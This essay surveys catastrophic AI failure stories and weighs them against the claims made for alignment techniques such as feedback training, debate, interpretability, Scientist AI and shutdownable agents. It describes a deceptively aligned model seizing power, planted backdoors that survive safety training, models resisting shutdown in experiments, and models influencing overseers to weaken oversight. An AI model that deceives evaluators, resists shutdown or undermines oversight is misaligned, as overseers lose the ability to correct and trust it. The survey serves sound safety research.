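# Catastrophic AI failure stories that no alignment technique claims to prevent

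## What a failure story is and what it means to address one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Alignment techniques are methods of training a system, overseeing its work or inspecting its internal workings. Some deal with everyday faults, such as a chatbot that flatters its users, but many exist because their inventors worry about far worse outcomes. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it involves widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, are a subset of catastrophic risks in Chin's scheme.

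A paper that presents an alignment technique usually names or implies a disaster that the technique should help to prevent. Other writing describes the disasters themselves. A disaster can be well known and widely feared even if nobody has published a technique that they claim would stop it. Finding such cases requires listing the stories and comparing them with what inventors say about their techniques. The result depends a good deal on what counts as a story and what counts as a claim.

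### The parts of a failure story

A failure story is an account of how AI leads to catastrophe. It has a starting point, a chain of causal steps, and a point after which recovery is impossible or very unlikely. Researchers more often say "threat model", a term from computer security. Chin avoids the related phrase "threat modeling" because it suggests an attacker, and some of the ways AI could go badly wrong involve no attacker.

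In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah divides a failure story into a development model, which describes how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system then leads to existential catastrophe. Shah wants both because the risk model helps researchers find a solution and the development model helps ensure that the solution applies to real systems. Chin divides the path to harm into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

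Together, these schemes suggest four questions to ask of any story. Under what conditions does it start? Does the fault lie with a person with bad intentions, a system with the wrong goal, a system that simply fails, or nobody in particular? What are the steps? When does it become too late?

A story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra shows the parts clearly. Her 2022 essay argues that the easiest path to transformative AI probably ends in an AI takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. Zac Kenton, Shah and colleagues on DeepMind's alignment team summarised the story in *Threat Model Literature Review*, a November 2022 survey of ten such stories. The story assumes three starting conditions: AI companies race to train powerful models, a training method based on human feedback across many different tasks keeps working as models grow, and the companies take only the most basic precautions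 against a takeover. One company trains a model, which Cotra calls Alex, and later runs many copies of it to automate science. The fault lies with the goals that Alex acquires, though a reader could fairly blame the company as well.

Human evaluators reward Alex for competence, and for behaving safely as far as they can tell. Alex becomes a capable planner that pursues long-term goals. It also develops situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is a machine-learning model, how its developers trained it, and how its evaluators think. It can then earn more reward by appearing aligned while deceiving its evaluators, and it does so as long as people hold control. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue different goals later. When human control slips, Alex has a motive to seize power, because power would let it direct its own time and resources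 permanently. The loss of control becomes irreversible once Alex can defeat any attempt to regain it, perhaps by eliminating the people who might try.

A technique can address this story by preventing one of its necessary steps. Cotra argues that better feedback, more varied training data and a requirement that Alex explain itself probably would not help enough, because they change the test but not Alex's motive for gaming it. Cotra considers it more promising, though less explored at the time, to use training methods in which AI systems debate one another, to select for the right motives using interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and to supervise how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. Removing one of the story's starting assumptions would also work. For example, a treaty that ended the race might prevent the takeover, but it would not be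 an alignment technique.

Some stories have no turning point as clear as Alex breaking free. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a world where people have made AI systems collectively much more powerful than themselves. Eventually, he said, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes", because by then almost all the actors in the world are AI systems that oppose doing so. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) offers the British colonisation of New Zealand as a historical parallel. Each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first, but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict. It would be hard to name the year in which the Māori's loss became irreversible, and a slow AI catastrophe could be just as hard to date.

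### The single-system test

The single-system test is to ask whether the story would still happen if each AI system did exactly what its developer intended. It separates the disasters that better alignment could in principle prevent from those it would not. "Intended" means what the developer actually wanted, which may differ from the score or instruction the developer wrote down.

A method that made Alex do what the company intended would prevent the failure in Alex's story, because the company never wanted a model that deceives it. Such a method would not prevent the dangers in *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay about what remains after researchers have solved alignment. One is economic dominance, in which AI-powered economies outcompete all others and concentrate wealth and power. Another is political dominance, in which whoever controls the AI sets global policy. In both cases,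 the AI systems are doing what they were told to do. According to the essay, wider access to advanced AI is unlikely to solve the problem, because it depends on the first actor being generous enough to share the technology.

People sometimes disagree about whether a technique addresses a failure story. The DeepMind review includes the "Production Web", a story by the researcher Andrew Critch in which competition drives company after company to hand its work to AI until an automated economy uses up what people need to live. The outcome doesn't depend on which company goes first. The only weakness the reviewers list is an objection from commenters, who thought such failures would no longer threaten humanity's existence once researchers had solved "single-single alignment", the problem of making one system serve one person or organisation. According to the review, Critch thinks the central problem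 is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that both alignment and cooperation need solving. The disagreement seems to be about whether the owners of faithful AI systems would use them to see the danger and strike a bargain, or would keep competing with better tools.

Misuse and honest error fit the test awkwardly. A model that helps a terrorist does what its user wants, but it goes against its developer's intent only if the developer wanted it to refuse. With an honest error, the developer intended the model's goal but not the mistake.

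### Eleven stories

No agreed list of AI catastrophes exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about the most advanced general-purpose systems, and Chin, after surveying about twenty taxonomies of AI risk, judged that the way overviews of catastrophic risk choose their categories is fairly subjective. The comparison of stories with techniques runs over these eleven:

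- Deceptive takeover: a model behaves well in training in order to pursue different goals later, and takes power once people can no longer stop it.
- Pursuit of a badly specified goal: developers train systems on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the systems pursue the stand-in until the damage is beyond repair.
- Catastrophic misuse by outsiders: a terrorist, criminal or hostile state uses a capable model to do mass harm.
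- Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover.
- Harm from groups of individually aligned systems: each system does what its own developer intended, and their combined behaviour produces a disaster that nobody chose.
- Power seized or locked in with obedient AI: a small group uses systems that follow its orders to take control, or to make its rule practically impossible to end.
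- A capability jump or a change of goals in systems far beyond human ability: safety methods that held for weaker systems stop working, or a system's goals shift after training.
- Severe honest error: a system pursues the intended goal and makes a mistake too large to undo.
- Destructive conflict between AI systems: systems that serve rival interests threaten, sabotage or fight one another at enormous cost to everyone else.
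- Mistreated digital minds: people create AI systems that can suffer, and harm them on a vast scale.
- A competitor who uses no safety technique: careful developers align their systems, and a careless one builds the system that causes the catastrophe.

Other lists would look different. Chin uses six categories, two of which (cyberattack, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) fall under misuse here, while a third, environmental risk, has no entry of its own among the eleven. Newcomers to the field now learn about several of the entries that don't require a misaligned AI. The reading list in MIT's *Week 4* includes work on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups alongside the classic arguments about power-seeking systems.

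The careless competitor differs from the other stories on the list because it explains how some other disaster could happen even after somebody has found a technique that works. It belongs there because safety often requires more money or reduces speed or performance. This burden, known as a safety tax, gives a rival a reason to skip the technique.

### What counts as addressing a story

Suppose a team publishes a method for detecting deception by reading a model's internal activity. The team makes a targeted claim if it says the method should prevent deceptive takeover or a necessary step in it. The claim is partial if the team says the method covers only one version of the story, or works only under stated conditions, such as on models no more capable than their overseers. The method might also reveal that a model is willing to help build a weapon, which is incidental help unless the team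 presents the method as a defence against misuse. If the team writes that it does not deal with governments that use obedient AI to entrench themselves, it has declared that story out of scope.

A gap is a story for which no published technique comes with a targeted or partial claim. Incidental help does not close a gap, because an ingenious reader can connect almost any technique to almost any disaster. Declaring a story out of scope does not close a gap either, though it shows that the researchers had thought of the story. Control means putting safeguards around a model to limit the harm it can do even if it is misaligned. It needs a separate mark in the comparison because it does not try to change what the model is trying to do.

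Authors could make the matching much easier by including something like the "X-Risk Sheets" proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a tool for safety researchers to analyse how their own papers bear on existential risk. Without such an analysis, a reader has to rely on the introduction and the stated limitations, and two careful readers may grade the same paper differently.

None of these grades measures whether a technique works. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from the premise that every alignment technique has failure modes, conditions under which there is a real chance that it will not provide safety. The common response is defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect techniques, and Dung and Mai ask whether those techniques fail independently or under the same conditions. A story with five targeted claims against it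 could be poorly defended if the same condition defeats all five. *Giving AIs safe motivations* counts as addressing the alignment problem, although it says its approach is not a solution, which it defines as a realistic, detailed plan that people could follow and confidently expect to succeed.

A failure story may go unaddressed for three reasons, and more than one can apply at once. It may be neglected, meaning that researchers could work on it but have not. It may be intractable, meaning that nobody knows how a technique could prevent it, or that no technique could. It may be implausible, meaning that it is too unlikely to need a defence.

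### How finely to divide the stories

If the only failure story were "AI causes a catastrophe", every alignment technique would address it, and we would find no gaps. But dividing stories too finely creates false gaps. There is probably no paper on preventing a takeover by a weather-forecasting model, but that isn't a real gap if the methods for Alex would work just as well.

The DeepMind review shows why this choice matters. It sorts the ten stories by technical cause and by the path to disaster. The causes include specification gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in its developers' feedback, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. Eight of the ten stories end in misaligned power-seeking, and the other two end in the interaction of multiple systems. The eight include Cotra's story of Alex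 and Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", in which capabilities increase suddenly and existing alignment techniques stop working. Anyone who counted defences against "misaligned power-seeking" as a whole would credit methods that deal with Alex as defences against the sharp left turn, even though the premise of that story is that such methods fail.

The reviewers felt the same tension in particular entries. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) divides the case for concern into six premises that must all hold, and the version under review put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5 percent. The reviewers considered it a strength that the argument covers many other threat models, but added that this might also be a weakness, since specificity matters. With Alex, by contrast, they thought the particular training method might be an unnecessary detail, because anything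 that produces a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* later judged the review's classification inadequate and sought finer distinctions among the technical causes.

A workable rule is to treat two stories as separate when a technique could do everything it claims about one and leave the other unaffected. Among the eleven stories, the rule is hardest to apply to *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Part I predicts that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow-rolling catastrophe. In Clarke's summary, people deploy AI systems across law enforcement, legislation and the market to optimise easily measured proxies for what they care about. The systems gain more and more influence, and by the time the proxies diverge from the real goals, people cannot take that influence back.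 Part II adds systems that seek influence for themselves. The DeepMind reviewers thought that Christiano had probably imagined power-seeking in Part I too, but they analysed a version without it, partly because that made it most different from the other stories.

A critic on the forum where the review appeared objected that this left no existential threat. For Part I to be a catastrophe in its own right, something has to make the bad outcome permanent, and Clarke had proposed five mechanisms. The critic rejected each as a route to existential catastrophe from misaligned AI that does not seek power:

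| Clarke's mechanism | The critic's answer |
|---|---|
| Short-term incentives: whoever declines to use such systems falls behind | No reason to think this gets much worse over centuries, so it is not permanent |
| Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems block reform | The trouble is the developers' bad values, so aligning AI with developers is beside the point |
| Genuine ambiguity: life improves for a while, so it is unclear whether anything is wrong | The same answer as for short-term incentives |
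| Dependency: society can no longer function without the systems | This locks in AI, not misaligned AI; YouTube changed its click-maximising algorithm without giving up recommendations |
| Opposition: the systems themselves resist correction | This is power-seeking |

In a comment on Clarke's post, Donald Hobson also expected the stories to converge. He reasoned that pursuing almost any easily measured goal hard enough leads to AI systems that could wipe out humanity as a side effect.

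Another commenter on the review argued from the opposite side that training on human approval already rewards a model for actions that mislead its evaluators, whether or not it plans to gain power. If disaster would follow even without such a plan, the story that leaves it out should be more probable because it assumes less. One of the review's authors replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which helps nobody. The author argued that a good detail should cover a large share of the probability and give researchers a way to work on the problem, and that explicit deception does both. The author put the odds at perhaps 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. If a system knows that it is doing something its designers did not intend, researchers can look for ways to extract that knowledge. The commenter answered that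 a model might instead think "in ways which are selected for deceiving humans", much as people deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and that researchers would then need to search for something different and more general.

That last exchange is a good reason to keep the two stories apart, because a detector for deliberate deception could work perfectly and still miss a system that pursues a bad proxy without intending to deceive. The critic may well be right that the proxy story rarely becomes permanent without power-seeking, but that affects how likely the story is, and so whether a gap there would matter. The critic also drops regulatory capture from the argument because aligning AI with its developers would not help. That is a sensible reason to exclude it when choosing among alignment projects, as the DeepMind reviewers were, but a reason to include it in a search for catastrophes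 that no alignment technique claims to prevent.

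## What alignment techniques say they prevent

Most published alignment techniques belong to one of a few families, each usually meant to prevent a particular disaster. Researchers tend to name the disaster in the abstract or introduction, but give the conditions under which the technique should prevent it later, in passages on assumptions, scope or limitations. A reader who stops at the abstract will therefore often credit a technique with more than its inventors claim.

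### Learning from feedback

The most familiar technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method addresses the story in which an AI pursues a badly specified goal. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers let the system infer one from thousands of examples. Dung and Mai, who reviewed seven techniques proposed against catastrophic risk, call the safety reasoning straightforward: if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes safer outputs more likely.

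Training on human feedback requires raters who can recognise good work and a reward model that captures what they prefer. The first requirement gets harder to meet as systems improve. A rater may want to reward only true statements but be unable to tell which ones are true. The system then learns to produce whatever looks true to the rater, so training again targets a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Alex, the model that deceives its evaluators in Ajeya Cotra's story, was trained this way.

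An evaluator model can do some of the grading by judging another model's answers against a set of principles written by people, often called a constitution. This could provide more feedback, and feedback on harder tasks. According to Dung and Mai, it works even when developers build the evaluator and the model under training from the same starting point. They know of no demonstration in which the evaluator was much weaker than the model it graded, which would matter if one generation of models far outstripped the last. They also say the two models might collude.

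Both kinds of feedback make models more useful as well as safer, so companies need little persuasion to adopt them. The claim that they protect against badly specified goals is legitimate, but only to the extent that the evaluator's judgement is sound.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight addresses the same failure story with several methods that help people judge work they can't rate reliably on their own.

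In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard task into easier parts and gives them to weaker AI assistants. Together they can do more than the person could alone. Developers train a new model to reproduce what the team can do, give the person copies of that model as assistants, and repeat the cycle. The argument for safety is that everything the final model can do originated in work that a human supervised. The method assumes that people can keep splitting up tasks as they get harder, and it takes a great deal of human labour. Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art system built this way.

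Weak-to-strong generalisation requires less of the human. A weak supervisor uses its imperfect judgements to train a more capable model, in the hope that the stronger model will learn what the supervisor intended and outperform it. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that this happens, though not on every task. The effect was larger when they added a training term that increased the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, and when they used a series of increasingly capable models, each supervising the next. A deceptive model could undermine the process, and a sudden jump in capability would leave the supervisor too weak to give useful guidance.

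### A worked example: debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes. A long piece of work would still overwhelm the judge, so the debaters narrow the dispute to one step of the argument, then to one part of that step, until the judge has only a small question to settle. Good debaters can foresee where each line of argument leads, so the judge can rely on a single path through the argument instead of checking them all, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of which is better.

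In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time even to check. Real debaters have limits, and nobody knows how much of the result holds for them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to prevent a specific failure, in which an AI agent doing research inside an AI company sabotages that research, for instance by producing false results. The paper sketches a safety case, which is the set of reasons and evidence for thinking a system safe where people will use it. According to the abstract, debate serves "to teach the system to be honest" and further training keeps it honest once it is in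 use.

The abstract does mention that conditions apply, but a reader has to go through the body of the paper to see how demanding they are. "Honest" turns out to mean giving correct answers. The questions are about AI research, exclude value judgements, and are of a size that would have taken a person five to fifteen days in 2025. The agent is only slightly superhuman. It works in an isolated data centre, so the argument relies partly on control as well as on training. Within this setting, debate should put an upper limit on the share of answers that are wrong. Four claims have to hold before that limit amounts to safety:

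| Claim | What it depends on | State of the evidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play well | Neither debater deliberately underperforms in training | No robust way to guarantee this; Buhl and colleagues call it a major gap |
| Playing well means answering correctly | Judges make no large systematic errors, and honest arguments win | A new form of debate may help honest arguments win; judging needs much more work |
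| The system stays honest in use | Developers keep training it on debates about its current work | Fairly simple, if developers set up the training correctly |
| The remaining errors cannot add up to disaster | Each wrong decision does little damage | Plausible in the restricted setting, but not where a few errors could be catastrophic |

The human judge in the second row is mostly simulated, so errors may come from people judging wrongly or from the simulation misrepresenting them. Random errors should average out over training, but a bias that debaters can exploit would not. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges on mathematics, where someone can check the answer, but admit that good results there may not carry over to other subjects.

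In a debate between AI systems, the honest argument may not win, because a false argument can contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a practical amount of time. In older forms of debate, a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw. Prover-estimator debate, a newer form, has one system break its case into smaller claims while the other assigns a probability to each. It answers only questions where small changes in those probabilities would not change the conclusion. On other questions it gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

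Experiments so far give limited support for debate. It has helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the benefit has not carried over to experiments where that advantage was small or absent. This is a concern because debate was designed for debaters that are smarter than the judge, not just better informed.

The last row of the table matters most for deceptive takeover. Suppose that any single decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, and that developers retrain the system every k decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, would be at most a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on average loss per decision shrinks over time. But the guarantee is of little use if ρ is enormous, as it is when a model is waiting for one good opportunity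 to seize power. Buhl and colleagues offer early ideas for extending the argument to high-stakes settings, but for now their claim covers sabotage spread over many small decisions and not a single decisive betrayal. Even for this smaller claim, they do not think it "currently possible to make a strong alignment argument" from the sketch.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general. Established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have tended to write theirs after development, to justify deployment. Safety cases written this way may well protect less, but they are unusually helpful for learning what a technique is for, because their writers have to set out the failure story and every condition.

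### Interpretability and training against deception

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity rather than only what it says. In representation engineering, they show a model many inputs that involve a concept such as honesty or aversion to power, record its internal activity, and search for a pattern that tracks the concept. They can then strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model runs. Circuit breakers, a related method, train a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it begins to produce something harmful. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which split the activity into many separate, recognisable concepts.

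The choice of honesty and power as concepts shows that the method is aimed at deceptive takeover. It works only if dangerous behaviour has a stable internal pattern that researchers can find. Dung and Mai add that a model that became deceptive early in training might mislead the tools, and that training a model on the tools' output could teach it to deceive more effectively.

Representation engineering has a more modest use with some evidence behind it. Dung and Mai think it could probably guard against cases where fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated areas. Researchers found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could have this effect. Others traced the effect to internal patterns associated with malicious personas that the model had picked up from its original training data. Dung and Mai also cite the interpretability researcher Neel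 Nanda, who argues that the field should treat interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

A developer could also try to train deception away directly. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The misbehavior could survive a combination of human feedback, fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples, and adversarial training. Because the experimenters planted it themselves, the result doesn't show how often similar behavior would arise on its own, but it does make it hard to claim that standard training would remove a hidden disposition.

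### Safeguards against misuse

Misuse by outsiders needs a different defence, because the danger comes from the user and the model may be doing just what it was asked. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and try to remove particular knowledge after training (unlearning). They also run separate classifiers that check requests and answers while people use the model, and can use circuit breakers against misuse too.

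These techniques are usually easy to match to a story. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons has almost no other purpose, so its developers are in effect making a targeted claim. Feedback training is harder to match. Companies use it to stop models from insulting customers as well as from assisting terrorists, so it counts as a defence against catastrophic misuse only where the developers present it as one.

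Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use and improve its filters. It can no longer do so once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Researchers are still working on safeguards that would survive publication. Protection is imperfect even when the weights stay private. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which Dung and Mai quote, found progress but concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

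### Scientist AI

Another approach to preventing takeover is to build AI systems that have no goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. Scientists could use it to speed up their research. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the risk of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocking the action if that risk is too high.

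They claim to prevent accidental loss of control, which can happen because developers specify a goal badly or because a system learns the wrong goal from good training. They also state that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse", since somebody could use the system's answers to build an unguarded agent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the project's formal argument about the predictor, the system's central component. It describes three stages, the first of which is preparing the data. If an article says that a drug works, the data record that its author claimed so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the drug works. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and completed computations count as observed facts. This is meant to keep the predictor from simply imitating people, who have goals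 and sometimes lie.

In the second stage, training, the predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to a statement after combining prior beliefs with all the data. Training never rewards a prediction for its effect on the world. This rules out, for example, choosing between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used them. In the last stage, a guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the estimated risk of harm above a set threshold.

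Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. The main theorem limits how likely that is:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a large disaster would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours such a pattern. The theorem bounds the risk if both arguments are correct, but it doesn't prove either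 of them.

In a 2025 paper, the researchers described Scientist AI as "trustworthy and safe by design", but their 2026 paper has a passage on what it does not establish. The many exclusions include "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute", deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, and the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor. The guarantee covers a single predictor, and the researchers leave groups of interacting predictors to future work. They measure safety against the ideal reasoner's estimate, so even a perfectly trained predictor could miss a hazard that its data did not indicate. They list requirements for preparing the data but give no algorithm that meets them.

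The remaining claim is that the technique prevents systems from developing hidden goals in training, which is a necessary step in deceptive takeover. Dung and Mai expect systems built this way to be considerably less capable than conventional ones for the foreseeable future, which would tempt developers to build something else.

### Agents that do not resist shutdown

A misaligned agent is much less dangerous if people can switch it off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) assumes that developers may fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. It proposes POST-Agency as a third line of defence that should be simpler to train than either of those.

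A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but not between those of different lengths. This condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

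Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip immediately and has a 10 percent chance of staying on to make two more. If it resists, it can't make that first paperclip, but it has a 90 percent chance of staying on to make two. An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist, because resisting gives 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares outcomes of the same length. If it is shut down early, allowing shutdown gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. If it stays on, allowing shutdown gives three and resisting gives two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the neutral agent allows it even though its goal is thoroughly misaligned.

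The result requires that resisting shutdown set back the agent's goal at least slightly. Thornley argues that it almost always does, because resisting takes time and resources that could have gone toward that goal. But an agent might put its paperclip factory on top of the only off switch because the spot was convenient, or create other agents that don't share its neutrality. The proposal is also narrower than corrigibility, under which an agent not only allows shutdown but also accepts modification and repairs its own safety measures.

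Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained small agents to satisfy POST. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent played repeated rounds without being able to remember earlier ones. The reward for a coin of value c was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, i is the round number, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had split its choices evenly. Choosing one length more often than that shrinks the reward, and an agent with no memory can avoid the penalty only by choosing at random.

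On new grids, the agents collected about 74 percent of what was available for their chosen run length. Agents with ordinary rewards collected 67 or 64 percent, depending on the training algorithm. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice versions of the task. On 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, while the model with ordinary training chose the long run every time.

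A further test, closer to the real worry, gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. It did so 91 percent of the time after ordinary training and 47 percent after the new training. That is a large drop, but 47 percent is close to chance. The prompts made influencing the overseer the worse choice for any given run length, so Thornley's theory implies that a fully neutral agent would decline. Cullen and colleagues have not tested whether agents trained to satisfy POST become neutral in uncertain environments, and they list the simplicity of their agents as a limitation. They describe POST as "a backstop in case of misalignment", which is a claim to guard against one step in the takeover story.

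In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the backstop sacrifices too much usefulness. Even if a longer run would let an agent collect vastly more coins, an agent trained this way still chooses the short run about half the time, and there is no limit to how much it can lose by doing so. The experiments' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares only runs of the same length. Thornley answers that agents in the real world can rarely be certain how long they will run, so neutral agents can still invest, for example by giving up a dollar now for three dollars later if they might still be running then. This answers part of the objection, but a neutral agent would still have no reason to give up anything to keep running, even when its user would want it to.

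Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as serious as the literature suggests. In what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, carried on anyway between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind removed the behaviour in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. Nothing in the task would have caused serious harm, and Thorstad argues that an agent with some regard for human wishes would treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that something was wrong.

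That seems right about the experiments, which provide little evidence about catastrophes. But POST is for agents that have no such regard, so the argument depends on how likely developers are to build such an agent by mistake.

### The three stories with the most defenders

Most of the targeted claims concern deceptive takeover, badly specified goals and misuse by outsiders. Even these three get uneven attention. Techniques against takeover address several steps, from the hidden goal to the resistance to shutdown, while feedback and scalable oversight both mostly aim to improve the quality of the judgement that a system learns from.

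The failures in the three stories remain unsolved. Relying on debate would require a guarantee that nobody yet knows how to give, and building Scientist AI would first require inventing a way to prepare the data. The researchers who proposed these techniques acknowledge this.

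## What developers' safety plans leave out

Leading AI companies publish plans that describe which dangers they intend to guard against and how. Some plans also name dangers that the company will not try to address, and these passages are especially useful for finding gaps. If a plan doesn't mention a failure story, the planners may never have thought of it, or they may cover it under another name. A written exclusion shows that they considered the danger and left it out, and it usually comes with a reason. Planners also have little motive to invent exclusions, because exclusions make a plan look less complete. However, an exclusion applies to only one developer at one time, and someone else may offer the missing defence.

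### Mistakes and structural risks

Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), is the most explicit about what it omits. It aims to prevent harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. It covers AI systems that perform at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks by the kind of defence each one needs, which depends largely on who, if anyone, intends harm.

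| Risk area | What happens | Does the plan address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | No |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person or one system would not have prevented it | No |

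"Knowingly" has a broad meaning here, because a system counts as knowing any information it contains, even if it could not put that information into words. The plan's main defence against misalignment is to help overseers learn everything the system knows about its own output, so that they can reject outputs produced for bad reasons. This would not prevent a mistake. If an AI designs a chemical compound with a destructive property that no part of the system predicted, an overseer could learn everything the AI knew and still approve the design.

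Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering can handle them. Testing and similar precautions have already made it extremely unlikely that a human mistake will cause harm on this scale, and they expect these to work about as well for AI. They suggest making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions before they take effect, and introducing them in stages. But they consider a catastrophic mistake more plausible in original research, where an AI might invent something dangerous without realising it, and in military use, where armed forces might adopt AI despite the risks because their rivals do. The military case weakens their argument, since the pressure to compete would make it harder to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

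They exclude structural risks for a different reason. They say that each risk may need its own solution, that many require new norms or institutions, and that people may have to settle politically what would count as a solution. An AI developer can't do much of this by itself. They don't call these risks unlikely. Their examples include AI systems gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities, surveillance that makes dictatorships more stable, and the ethical treatment of AI systems that might be conscious. By their own account, then, the plan leaves out at least three of the eleven failure stories: gradual disempowerment, the lock-in of power, and the mistreatment of digital minds.

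The plan divides loss of control among its risk areas. Loss of control counts as misuse if someone deliberately sets an AI loose, and as misalignment if the AI escapes control on its own initiative. If people hand over control bit by bit, it counts as a structural risk, which the plan does not address.

A seizure of power by the developer is also outside the two areas that the plan covers, misuse and misalignment. If a company trains an obedient model to help it take over a country, this is not misuse in DeepMind's sense, because the developer intends the harm. The model is not misaligned either, because it does what the developer wants.

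Shah and colleagues reply that their work will still help with structural risks. If developers can align a model with any target they choose, regulators can require behaviour that is hard to define in precise rules. For example, a law might forbid AI companions from encouraging unhealthy dependence, and developers could then train their models to comply. This benefit is real but incidental. Somebody would first have to settle on the requirement and make every developer follow it, and an authoritarian government could use the same techniques to make models loyal to itself.

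### Dangers left for later

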